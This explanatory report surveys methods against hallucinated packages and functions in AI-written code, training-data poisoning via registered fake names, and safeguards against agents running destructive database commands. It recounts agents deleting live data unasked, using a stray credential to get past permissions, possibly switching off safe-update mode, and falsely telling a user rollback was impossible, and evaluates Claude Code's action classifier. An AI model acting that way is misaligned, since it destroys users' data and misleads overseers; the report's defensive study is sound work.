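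Zhang and colleagues tested retrieval on the 230 Python tasks they had used to categorize hallucinations. They cut each project's source files into overlapping 20-line pieces, starting a new piece every two lines and leaving out the reference solution. They scored each piece by its Jaccard index with the task description, which is the number of words the two share divided by the number of different words in both combined. They added the ten highest-scoring pieces to the prompt.

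All six models solved slightly more tasks when the prompt included retrieved code. GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate rose from 10.40% to 12.61%. CodeLlama gained the most, from 2.17% to 5.22%, or about seven more tasks out of 230. In one task, GPT-3.5-Turbo had called `self.items.popitem()`, which did not exist in the project. With retrieved code, it correctly wrote `self.pop()`. Zhang and colleagues counted solved tasks, not hallucinations, so the figures don't show how many invented references retrieval prevented.

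Matching words can also find the wrong code. Suppose the task is "remove expired sessions" and the project contains these two functions:

```
purge_stale_sessions(store)
remove_expired_files(path)
```

The first function does what the task requires but shares only one of six different words with it, for a score of 0.17. The second deletes files, but it shares two of five words and scores 0.40. If the prompt includes only the second, the model may follow its pattern and call `remove_expired_sessions`, which doesn't exist.

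The 2024 baseline study of invented packages tested adding retrieved package descriptions to prompts. Its researchers had Llama 2 write questions that each of the 20,000 most popular PyPI packages could help answer, which gave them 65,000 statements of the form "Package [x] could answer questions about [y]". They then added the five statements that most closely matched each prompt. The share of named packages that did not exist fell from 16.14% to 12.24% for DeepSeek 6.7B and from 26.28% to 13.40% for CodeLlama 7B.

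Every prompt received five statements, even when the task needed an obscure package or no package at all. In those cases all five suggestions were irrelevant, and they could make a model more likely to name a package without supplying the right one.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, found signs of this when they tested retrieval on five small open models. (A different group wrote *Beyond Functional Correctness*.) With retrieval, Llama 3 8B invented a smaller share of the packages it named, 4.79% instead of 4.93%. But it named more packages, and the share of answers with at least one invented package rose from 6.4% to 7.1%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the added information makes models overconfident. The rise could also be chance, since it amounts to seven more answers in 1,000.

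### Restricting package names during generation

Constrained decoding removes tokens that would break a rule before the software draws the next one. Unlike truncation sampling, it can remove even the most likely token. PackMonitor, the system that Liu and colleagues built, uses it to restrict Python package names to a list of the 706,618 names on PyPI:

1. In advance, PackMonitor converts the list into an automaton, a map of which characters can follow each other in a listed name.
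2. As the model writes, a parser keeps track of whether the text is prose, ordinary code or an install command. PackMonitor intervenes only after `pip install` in a block of code.
3. It then checks every token in the vocabulary. A token passes if at least one listed name begins with the text written so far plus that token.
4. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which gives the token a probability of exactly zero.
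5. It allows a space or line break only after a complete name.

One of Liu and colleagues' examples involves Protocol Buffers, a data format from Google. The Python package is called `protobuf`, but programs import it as `google.protobuf`, so a model may suggest `google-protobuf`, which is not on PyPI. Suppose the list held only `protobuf`, `google-auth` and `google-cloud-storage`, and the model had already written `pip install google-`:

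| Next token | Original probability | Probability under PackMonitor |
|---|---|---|
| `protobuf` | 90% | 0% |
| `auth` | 6% | 60% |
| `cloud` | 4% | 40% |

PackMonitor blocks the invented name but can't remove `google-`, which it allowed because real package names start that way. The developer ends up with a real package for either signing in to Google services or storing files with Google, but neither handles Protocol Buffers. The actual list contains many more continuations, but it doesn't indicate which package suits the task.

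In Liu and colleagues' tests, PackMonitor reduced the rate of invented packages to zero for all five models. This follows almost directly from the design, because PackMonitor permits only names on the same list that is used to identify invented ones. Scores on the HumanEval programming exercises did not change, but those exercises rarely call for an install command, so PackMonitor had few occasions to intervene. Neither result shows whether the recommended packages were the right ones.

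PackMonitor increased the average time per answer by 7% to 28%. Liu and colleagues put the delay at 0.05 to 0.3 seconds, but they measured 0.58 seconds for CodeLlama. Most of the potential delay comes from building the automaton, which takes about four seconds for a list the size of PyPI's. PackMonitor builds it once and then loads a stored copy in less than a tenth of a second.

Liu and colleagues tested the system only on `pip install` commands in chat answers, not with coding agents. It does not restrict import statements or files that list a project's required packages. It also needs access to the model's token scores during generation, so it suits companies that run their own models better than customers of a commercial service.

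### Restricting functions and types

Functions have no registry like PyPI, but many programming languages have a type system, which records what kind of value each variable holds and each function accepts. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) used this information to restrict the code that models write in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. Without the restriction, on average 94% of the compilation errors in the models' code came from breaking type rules and 6% from faulty syntax.

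In one of their examples, a model has to check whether a text contains a whole number. It has written this much:

```
const num = Number(text);
return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The variable `num` holds a number, but `parseInt` accepts only text. The study considers five ways to continue:

| Continuation | Result |
|---|---|
| `;` | Invalid syntax, because the parenthesis is still open |
| `ber` | Turns `num` into `number`, a variable that does not exist |
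| `()` | Treats a number as a function |
| `, 10)` | Passes a number where `parseInt` needs text |
| `.toString()` | Valid, because it converts the number to text |

Without restrictions, CodeLlama 34B generated `, 10)`, and the program did not compile. A syntax check would have ruled out only the semicolon. An ordinary compiler can't check the continuations either, because it would reject any unfinished program. Mündler and colleagues built an automaton that tracks the declared variables and their types. For each partial expression, it searches for operations that lead to the required type. Here it permits `.toString()` because that operation turns a number into text.

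This search also prevents invented references. If a model starts to write the name of a method that no declared type has, the automaton finds no valid completion and removes the tokens that lead to that name. To check calls to an outside library, the system would need type declarations that match the installed version.

The method more than halved compilation errors when models wrote new programs or translated existing ones. The number of correct programs rose by only 3.5% to 5.5%, so a model that had solved 500 tasks would now solve about 520 to 530. Many of the programs that newly compiled must therefore still have done the wrong thing. The tests covered models with 2 to 34 billion parameters and short exercises in a subset of TypeScript. Mündler and colleagues consider the extra running time reasonable because the checks need no additional calls to the model, but supporting another language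 requires a new automaton.

### Sending errors back to the model

A coding agent can correct many invented names without any of these restrictions because the tools it runs report them. For instance, it might try to install the wrong package for Protocol Buffers:

```
pip install google-protobuf
ERROR: No matching distribution found for google-protobuf
```

After reading the error, the agent can search the documentation, find `protobuf` and install that instead. Compilers and type checkers also report invented functions, and tests can expose code that runs but gives wrong results.

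Each tool can miss invented code. Python normally looks up a function only when the program reaches the call, so an invented function in rarely used code can go unnoticed for months. Tests can miss one too, because developers often replace a web service with a stand-in, and Python's standard `Mock` object accepts almost any method name by default. A test that uses it may pass even though the real service has no such method.

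An error message also doesn't give the model the right name. Mündler and colleagues asked models to repair programs that did not compile, and found that type constraints on their output increased the number of working repairs by 37% on average. Without the constraints, the models had therefore failed on many programs that they could fix with more guidance.

Feedback is weaker still when it comes from the model itself. In the 2024 baseline study, researchers asked each model whether the packages it had named were valid and had it rewrite its answer up to five times if it judged any invalid. DeepSeek's rate of invented packages fell from 16.14% to 13.04%, but CodeLlama's fell only from 26.28% to 25.51%. CodeLlama seldom rewrote its answers because it accepts most names as valid, a weakness that wouldn't affect a registry lookup.

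### When an attacker has registered the name

Once somebody has published a package under the invented name, the install succeeds and the agent gets no error to correct. Retrying with other names can also increase the risk. At the registration rate of about 1% that Churilov found, an agent that tried three invented names in turn would have about a 3% chance of installing a stranger's package, though not necessarily a malicious one.

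A more careful check can look at the package's record as well as its name. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, built a detector that gives each warning a probability:

| What the detector finds on PyPI | Initial probability |
|---|---|
| No package, but a real name one character away | 0.99 |
| No package | 0.98 |
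| A package less than 180 days old with a single release | 0.40 |
| A package less than 180 days old with no named author | 0.30 |
| A package less than 180 days old with an empty or one-word description | 0.25 |

If several rows apply, the detector uses the highest probability. It can also learn from human reviews. The 0.30 comes from treating the rule as if three of ten earlier warnings had been correct. After *s* correct warnings and *f* false alarms, the probability becomes:

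(3 + s) / (10 + s + f)

Twenty false alarms in a row would reduce it to 3/30, or 0.10, by Hillah and colleagues' formula, although they print 0.13. The researchers estimated the starting values for registered packages rather than using measured rates.

Hillah and colleagues tested the detector on code from six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. After matching import names such as `cv2` to their packages, they found no invented imports in 1,134 answers to 189 tasks from BigCodeBench. Their conclusion that current models hardly ever invent packages in realistic use goes too far, because Churilov found invented packages in 2% to 3% of answers, including those from Claude Sonnet 4.6. BigCodeBench tasks mostly call for well-known libraries, which models are unlikely to get wrong, and Hillah and colleagues did not count names in install commands.

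Hillah and colleagues also wrote 100 prompts that asked for obscure or invented libraries by name. Of the 600 answers, 244 (41%) imported a package that did not exist. Checking package records added ten warnings, all about two real packages, `pyzenith` and `chartcraft`. Both were new and had no named author, but the researchers do not claim that either is malicious. The test therefore shows that the detector flags new packages, but it does not show that the detector can detect an attack.

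Each of the ten warnings had a probability of 0.30, so a system that blocks packages only above 0.5 would have let both packages through. A threshold below 0.30 would block them, but it would also block many legitimate new projects. A missing author is weak evidence against a package, because Python's packaging rules put the author's name in the email field when a project provides both a name and an email address, so the author field can be empty even when the project names its author.

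### Fine-tuning on valid answers

Further training on selected examples, called fine-tuning, can make a model less likely to invent names, which also helps users who run no checks. In the 2024 baseline study, researchers collected the package lists that models had produced, removed every invented name and fine-tuned models on the remaining 560,000 answers. DeepSeek's rate of invented packages fell from 16.14% to 2.66%, and CodeLlama's from 26.28% to 10.27%.

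The models became worse at programming, however. DeepSeek's score on HumanEval fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. Liu and colleagues report a larger drop for CodeLlama, from 18.3% to 4.3%. They also found that the fine-tuned models often ignored instructions about the format of their answers. This may be because the training examples taught the models to respond with lists of packages and gave them no practice in writing code.

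### Unlearning invented names

Spracklen, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tried to avoid this damage by training mainly on the package names themselves. Their method, adaptive unlearning, repeats four steps:

1. The model answers a set of programming requests and lists the packages it would use.
2. Software looks up each package on PyPI and sorts the tokens into three groups: valid package names, invented package names and all other text.
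3. Training makes the valid names more likely and the invented ones less likely, and keeps the other text close to what the model would have written before.
4. When a request no longer leads to invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it so that training doesn't depend on one particular phrasing.

Training minimizes a weighted sum of three penalties:

L = CE(valid names) + 1.25 × NPO(invented names) + CE(other text)

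CE is the cross-entropy loss, as in pretraining. NPO stands for negative preference optimization. If r is the probability of an invented name divided by its probability in the original model, the NPO penalty is:

ln(1 + r^β)

The constant β controls the strength of the effect. With β = 1, the penalty is 0.69 at the start, when r = 1. It falls to 0.10 once the name is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.01 at a hundredth. Making a rare name even less likely therefore reduces the penalty very little. A simpler method, gradient ascent, keeps rewarding the model for making the name less likely, which can eventually damage the model's other abilities.

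The third group of tokens was essential. When an early version trained the model only on package names, the model lost much of its coding ability and sometimes repeated itself endlessly.

Spracklen and colleagues tested the method on two DeepSeek-Coder models. The average coding score covers four sets of programming exercises:

| Model | Invented packages before | After | Coding score before | After |
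|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 21.23% | 2.56% | 66.98 | 68.57 |
| 16 billion parameters | 27.75% | 6.13% | 77.40 | 73.17 |

This is a much better tradeoff than the earlier fine-tuning, but the larger model's coding score still fell by four points. Gradient ascent left that score almost unchanged at 77.35, but reduced invented packages only to 13.75%. On the smaller model, rewarding valid names alone or penalizing invented names alone left the rate at about 12%, so the method needs both. Without the rewording step, the rate stayed above 10%.

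The evidence that the method works on new tasks is limited. Spracklen and colleagues trained on only 20 requests, chosen because they produced many invented names, and tested on 40 new rewordings of the same requests. A model could do well on this test by learning which packages suit those 20 tasks, so the results don't show how often it would invent packages for other tasks.

The side effects may also extend beyond package names. The researchers measured how much the model's probabilities had changed using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed. For the smaller model, the divergence was 1.42 for package recommendations and only 0.08 for ordinary code, but it was 0.99 for answers to general instructions.

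One of the paper's examples shows the limits of using PyPI to decide which package names are valid. For a request about a web framework, training replaced the invented packages `wsgi` and `asgi` with `uvicorn` and `wsgiref`. But `wsgiref` comes with Python, so nobody needs to install it. The training rewarded the name because PyPI also lists a package called `wsgiref`.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness by registering an invented name before training. The software then classifies the name as valid, and training makes the model recommend it more often. Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning and advise checking the package list for such registrations before training. An install-time check can start blocking a malicious package as soon as someone discovers it, but a model that has learned to recommend the package needs more training to stop.

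### What the methods leave out

None of these methods can distinguish a production database from a test one, because a statement like `DELETE FROM customers;` is valid on both. A type checker treats both databases' addresses as ordinary text. The code may pass its tests because they run on a test database.

Retrieval could help if it added a document to the prompt that stated which address belongs to production. But Zhang and colleagues searched only source code, and even a correct document would not show which database the current session is connected to.

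In the table below, percentages for invented packages are shares of all the packages a model named.

| Method | Failure it addresses | Measured effect | Models tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving project code | Missing knowledge of a project | 0.9 to 3.1 points more tasks solved | Six, up to GPT-3.5-Turbo | Longer prompts, and irrelevant code can mislead |
| Retrieving package descriptions | Invented packages | 16.14% to 12.24%; 26.28% to 13.40% | DeepSeek 6.7B; CodeLlama 7B | Longer prompts, and irrelevant suggestions |
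| PackMonitor | Invented packages in `pip install` commands | Reduced to 0% | Five, with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters | 7% to 28% more time; access to token scores |
| Type constraints | Invented functions and wrong types | Compilation errors more than halved | Several, with 2 to 34 billion parameters | A check on each token; a new automaton for each language |
| Compiler and test feedback | Names and behavior that cause an error | No separate figure in these studies | None | Extra runs and model calls |
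| Asking the model to check | Invented packages | 16.14% to 13.04%; 26.28% to 25.51% | DeepSeek 6.7B; CodeLlama 7B | Up to five rewrites |
| Checking package records | Invented names that someone has registered | Ten extra warnings, none shown to be an attack | Six, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 | False alarms about new projects |
| Fine-tuning | Invented packages | 16.14% to 2.66%; 26.28% to 10.27% | DeepSeek 6.7B; CodeLlama 7B | HumanEval score down 26 and 3 points |
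| Adaptive unlearning | Invented packages | 21.23% to 2.56%; 27.75% to 6.13% | DeepSeek-Coder 7B and 16B | Retraining; coding score up 1.6 points and down 4.2 |

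## Limiting the damage of a wrong command

An agent that mistakes production for staging can delete real data with a valid command. Some safeguards still work after such a mistake, because they block the command, limit what it deletes or make the deletion reversible.

### Why a written rule is not a restriction

Developers often include a rule such as "never delete production data" in an agent's instructions. The rule becomes part of the model's input and makes deletions less likely. Suppose an agent would reset the database after 2% of failed migrations, and the rule cuts this to 0.02%. In 10,000 failed migrations, the agent would still reset the database about twice, down from 200 times. The rule is also of little use if the agent mistakes the live database for a test copy.

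The database server checks whether the account has permission to run each command, and returns an error if it doesn't. The model's reasoning doesn't affect this check. If the agent's account lacks permission to delete anything, the agent may attempt 200 resets, and every one will fail.

But agents look for ways around the error. PocketOS's agent used a token from an unrelated file, so restricting one account helps only if the agent can't find credentials for a more powerful one. Written rules are still useful for actions that an agent sometimes needs to take, such as deleting sample data from staging, because a permission that allows sensible deletions also allows mistaken ones.

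### Permissions and separate credentials

A read-only role is a database account that can look at data but not change it. In PostgreSQL, an administrator can create one like this:

```
CREATE ROLE agent_read LOGIN PASSWORD 'PASSWORD';
GRANT SELECT ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA public TO agent_read;
```

If an agent logs in with this account and tries to run `DELETE FROM customers;`, the server rejects the command:

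```
ERROR:  permission denied for table customers
```

An agent that has to change data needs more rights than this, but not all of them. In MySQL, another database system, an account needs the DROP privilege to remove a table, according to MySQL's *DROP TABLE Statement*. TRUNCATE, which empties a table, requires the same privilege. An account with only the DELETE privilege can't run either command, though it can still delete every row. In PostgreSQL, only the owner can drop a database, so the agent's account should not own it.

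Separate credentials keep the production password out of the agent's reach. The project's `.env` file contains only the address of a development copy:

```
DATABASE_URL="postgresql://agent:PASSWORD@localhost:5432/shop_dev"
```

The hosting provider stores the production address and passes it to the live application at startup. If the agent runs `prisma migrate reset` in the project folder, the command reaches the development copy even if the agent doesn't check which database it is using. This protection is lost if a developer pastes the production address into the file.

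### Counting rows before committing

A transaction lets a developer see how many rows a command affects before making the change permanent. Suppose an agent wants to empty a staging table that should hold 20 sample customers:

```
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM customers;    -- PostgreSQL reports: DELETE 48210
ROLLBACK;
```

The count of 48,210 shows that something is wrong, and ROLLBACK restores the rows. COMMIT would have made the deletion permanent. This check can expose a wrong database as well as a missing WHERE clause, unless both databases hold similar numbers of rows. It doesn't help if the agent sends the DELETE and the COMMIT together without waiting for the count. A script that rolls the transaction back whenever the count exceeds a limit is more reliable.

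The two database systems differ in which commands they can roll back:

| Command in an open transaction | PostgreSQL | MySQL |
|---|---|---|
| DELETE | Yes | Yes, with the usual storage engine |
| TRUNCATE | Yes | No |
| DROP TABLE or ALTER TABLE | Yes | No |
| DROP DATABASE | No, the command fails | No |

PostgreSQL can reverse almost any change to a database's structure, as the PostgreSQL wiki's *Transactional DDL in PostgreSQL* explains. The exceptions are creating or dropping a whole database or a tablespace, a storage location for database files. PostgreSQL's documentation page *DROP DATABASE* warns that the command cannot be undone. The command fails if it is run inside a transaction or while anyone is connected to the database. On a busy production system this would usually prevent an accident, but the command's FORCE option tries to disconnect the other users first.

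MySQL's *Statements That Cannot Be Rolled Back* covers commands that create or drop databases and those that create, drop or alter tables. These commands can also make earlier changes permanent, because MySQL commits the open transaction before it runs them:

```
START TRANSACTION;
DELETE FROM customers;
CREATE TABLE customers_new (id INT);
ROLLBACK;
```

In PostgreSQL, the same sequence (with `BEGIN` as the usual first line) would restore the deleted customers. In MySQL, the `CREATE TABLE` command commits the deletion, so `ROLLBACK` can't undo it. An agent could easily get this wrong, since the code looks equally safe for both systems. MySQL's terminology can also mislead. Recent versions support "atomic" changes to tables, which means that a server crash can't leave a change half finished, but MySQL's documentation warns that these changes still end the open transaction.

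### Rejecting a DELETE without a suitable WHERE clause

MySQL's command-line program has a safe-update mode, which users turn on with the option `--safe-updates` or its alias, `--i-am-a-dummy`. In this mode, MySQL accepts an UPDATE or DELETE only if the statement picks out rows by a key, such as a customer's ID, or limits their number. It rejects the plain version:

```
DELETE FROM customers;
ERROR 1175: You are using safe update mode and you tried to update a table ...
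```

This catches a forgotten WHERE clause but not a wrong database, because `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 42;` is allowed on production too. It also doesn't block every large deletion, because `DELETE FROM customers LIMIT 100000;` satisfies the rule, and the rule doesn't apply to DROP TABLE or TRUNCATE.

Safe-update mode can also reject a reasonable statement. MySQL may return an error even when the WHERE clause contains a key, if the server does not use the index on that key. The MySQL bug report *sql_safe_updates behaves inconsistently between delete and select* traces one such rejection to a memory limit. An agent that gets this error can switch the mode off with `SET sql_safe_updates = 0;`. The mode is therefore good protection against slips but weak protection against an agent that may disable it to finish a task.

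### Delayed deletion and separate backups

With delayed deletion, often called soft deletion, a system hides data at first and erases it later. An online shop can do this with its own records:

```
UPDATE customers SET deleted_at = now() WHERE id = 42;
```

The application ignores customers with a date in this column, and a scheduled job erases them after 30 days. Until then, an engineer can restore a customer by clearing the date. The agent's account no longer needs the DELETE privilege, although the agent can still overwrite data with a wrong UPDATE.

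Hosting companies can delay the deletion of whole databases in the same way. The delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time, and it doesn't cover rows deleted from a database that still exists. The owner needs a backup to recover those rows. Vanlightly points out in *Remediation* that some deletions can be remedied only if the necessary controls were already in place.

A backup should be out of reach of any credential that can delete the original. For example, a scheduled job could run this command every night on a machine that the agent can't use, then copy the file to a storage account at another company:

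```
pg_dump "$PRODUCTION_URL" > shop-backup.sql
```

The shop would then lose at most about a day of data, if the job works and somebody has tested restoring from the file.

### What Replit and Railway changed

After Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's live data in July 2025, the company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases "to prevent this categorically", as Tom's Hardware reported. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that the feature was soon in beta. Masad also said that Replit was working on a mode for planning without changing the code, which would give users a stronger safeguard than a written request for a code freeze.

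According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database. For most apps, it can read production data through a read-only copy. `DATABASE_URL` points to the development database in the agent's sessions and to the production database in the published app. Changes to the database's structure reach production only when the user publishes the app. Replit then flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a migrated copy of production and waits for approval.

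This restriction addresses the cause of the 2025 accident, but users can still lose data in other ways. If the agent renames `phone` to `phone_number` in development, the user has to confirm the rename when publishing, or Replit drops the old column's data. Users can also connect an app to an outside database, which Replit's separation presumably doesn't protect. Under Replit's older system, copying an app also copied its database address, so both apps used the same data. Replit shut down these shared databases on June 8, 2026, almost a year after the accident.

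Replit's agent had also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's company, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollbacks. The current rules are still easy to misunderstand, because by default a rollback restores the app's code but not its database. Users can include the development database in a rollback, but they have to restore the production database separately. A removed production database can be recovered for seven days.

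Railway made its changes after the PocketOS deletion in April 2026. It now delays deletions through its API by 48 hours and also delays the deletion of backups, so backups should no longer disappear from the dashboard along with the volume. Abdelwahab also promises to review the page where users create tokens, but doesn't announce a token that could manage web domains without also being able to delete volumes.

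He writes that the same problem "can't happen moving forward". That may be true of volumes, but the delay doesn't apply to a DELETE statement, which goes to the database and not through Railway's API. Railway also lets administrators disable certain actions for other team members, but at the time of his article, the two available policies covered public web addresses and network connections, not deletions.

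For agents, Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own connector over the general API. The connector uses short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target within those projects, so Abdelwahab goes too far when he claims that the connector's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". The more useful protection is that no long-lived token has to be stored in a file where an agent might find it.

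### How well people check commands

A person can still reject a dangerous command that technical restrictions don't block. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked users by default to approve every file change and command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. This rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because careful users would also approve 97% of the prompts if 97% of the proposed actions were safe.

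Other figures suggest that many users would rather not be asked for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. Many have also created rules that let any Python program run without approval. Such a rule permits almost everything, since a Python program can, for example, connect to a database and empty it.

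Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, an automated check that screens each action before it runs. It flags actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

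To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic then checked whether the classifier would have blocked the same commands:

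| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

(Anthropic gives the 800, the 6 and the totals for rejected and blocked commands. The other numbers follow from them.)

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. Requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, so in this experiment human approval would have added almost nothing to the classifier.

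The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after seeing 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely reason, but the least careful testers may also have clicked through more prompts and so made up more of the late results. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product and published it to explain a change it was making to that product. The testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer working on a live system, though knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. The experiment is convincing evidence that people miss obvious dangers when they have to approve one command after another, but 13.6% is not a reliable estimate for engineers looking after their own database.

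The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas a command based on a false assumption may look routine. A tester can see the danger in a command that wipes a disk by reading it, but reading `npx prisma migrate reset` doesn't show whether the project's settings point to production.

### What the classifier can miss

A classifier is a much better safeguard than a rule in the agent's instructions because it can stop a command that the agent has already generated. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts that automatic checks are better than constant requests for approval, but emphasizes that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

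Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026, using only those from users who had agreed to share their data. A model rated how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database counted as 7 out of 10. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested.

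Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in experience or the kind of work they gave the agent. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. For example, if each mode produced 63 harmful sessions, but the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The comparison agrees with the experiment, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference, and neither percentage is the risk in an ordinary session.

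*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of an earlier version, reported a much higher miss rate on loosely specified tasks. Anthropic had warned in its original announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier might allow a risky action if the user's intention was ambiguous or if it knew too little about the environment.

That second weakness matters most for databases. If nothing in the session shows that the connection leads to production, neither the agent nor the classifier has that information. Anthropic has addressed a similar problem in Git by giving the classifier the repository's current status before a command such as `git reset --hard`, so it can now check whether the command would discard unsaved work. A similar check for databases could look up the server's address and the number of rows in the table before the classifier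 judges a DELETE.

How often a classifier blocks harmless commands also matters, since one that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 planted commands. Anthropic's August article gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment. It reports that about 10% of recent sessions at Gusto, a customer, included a blocked action, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. The figure doesn't show how many of those actions were dangerous.

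### What people should still review

The poor results for individual commands don't justify removing human review altogether. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections are probably about software design rather than safety, but they show that users read plans and are willing to object. Reviewing a plan also takes one decision about the whole task, while individual prompts may require 50 decisions about parts of it.

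People can also know things that the model doesn't. The developer of an online shop may recognize `db.example.com` as the live server at once, even if nothing in the project identifies it. To use that knowledge, the developer has to see the address. Compare two requests for approval:

```
Run npx prisma migrate reset?
Delete all 22 tables on db.example.com, including 48,210 customers?
```

Both could describe the same action, but only the second gives the developer a reason to stop. Software should fill in the address and the count by querying the server, because an agent that writes the request itself may repeat its false assumption.

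Plans don't cover what an agent improvises when something goes wrong. By Crane's account, PocketOS's agent deleted the volume without being asked, so a plan for its original task probably wouldn't have included the deletion. Changes to production therefore need their own review, and Anthropic still recommends that users check high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A company can enforce this review by giving the production password only to an engineer. The agent then writes the migration and tests it on a copy of the database, and the engineer runs it on the live one.
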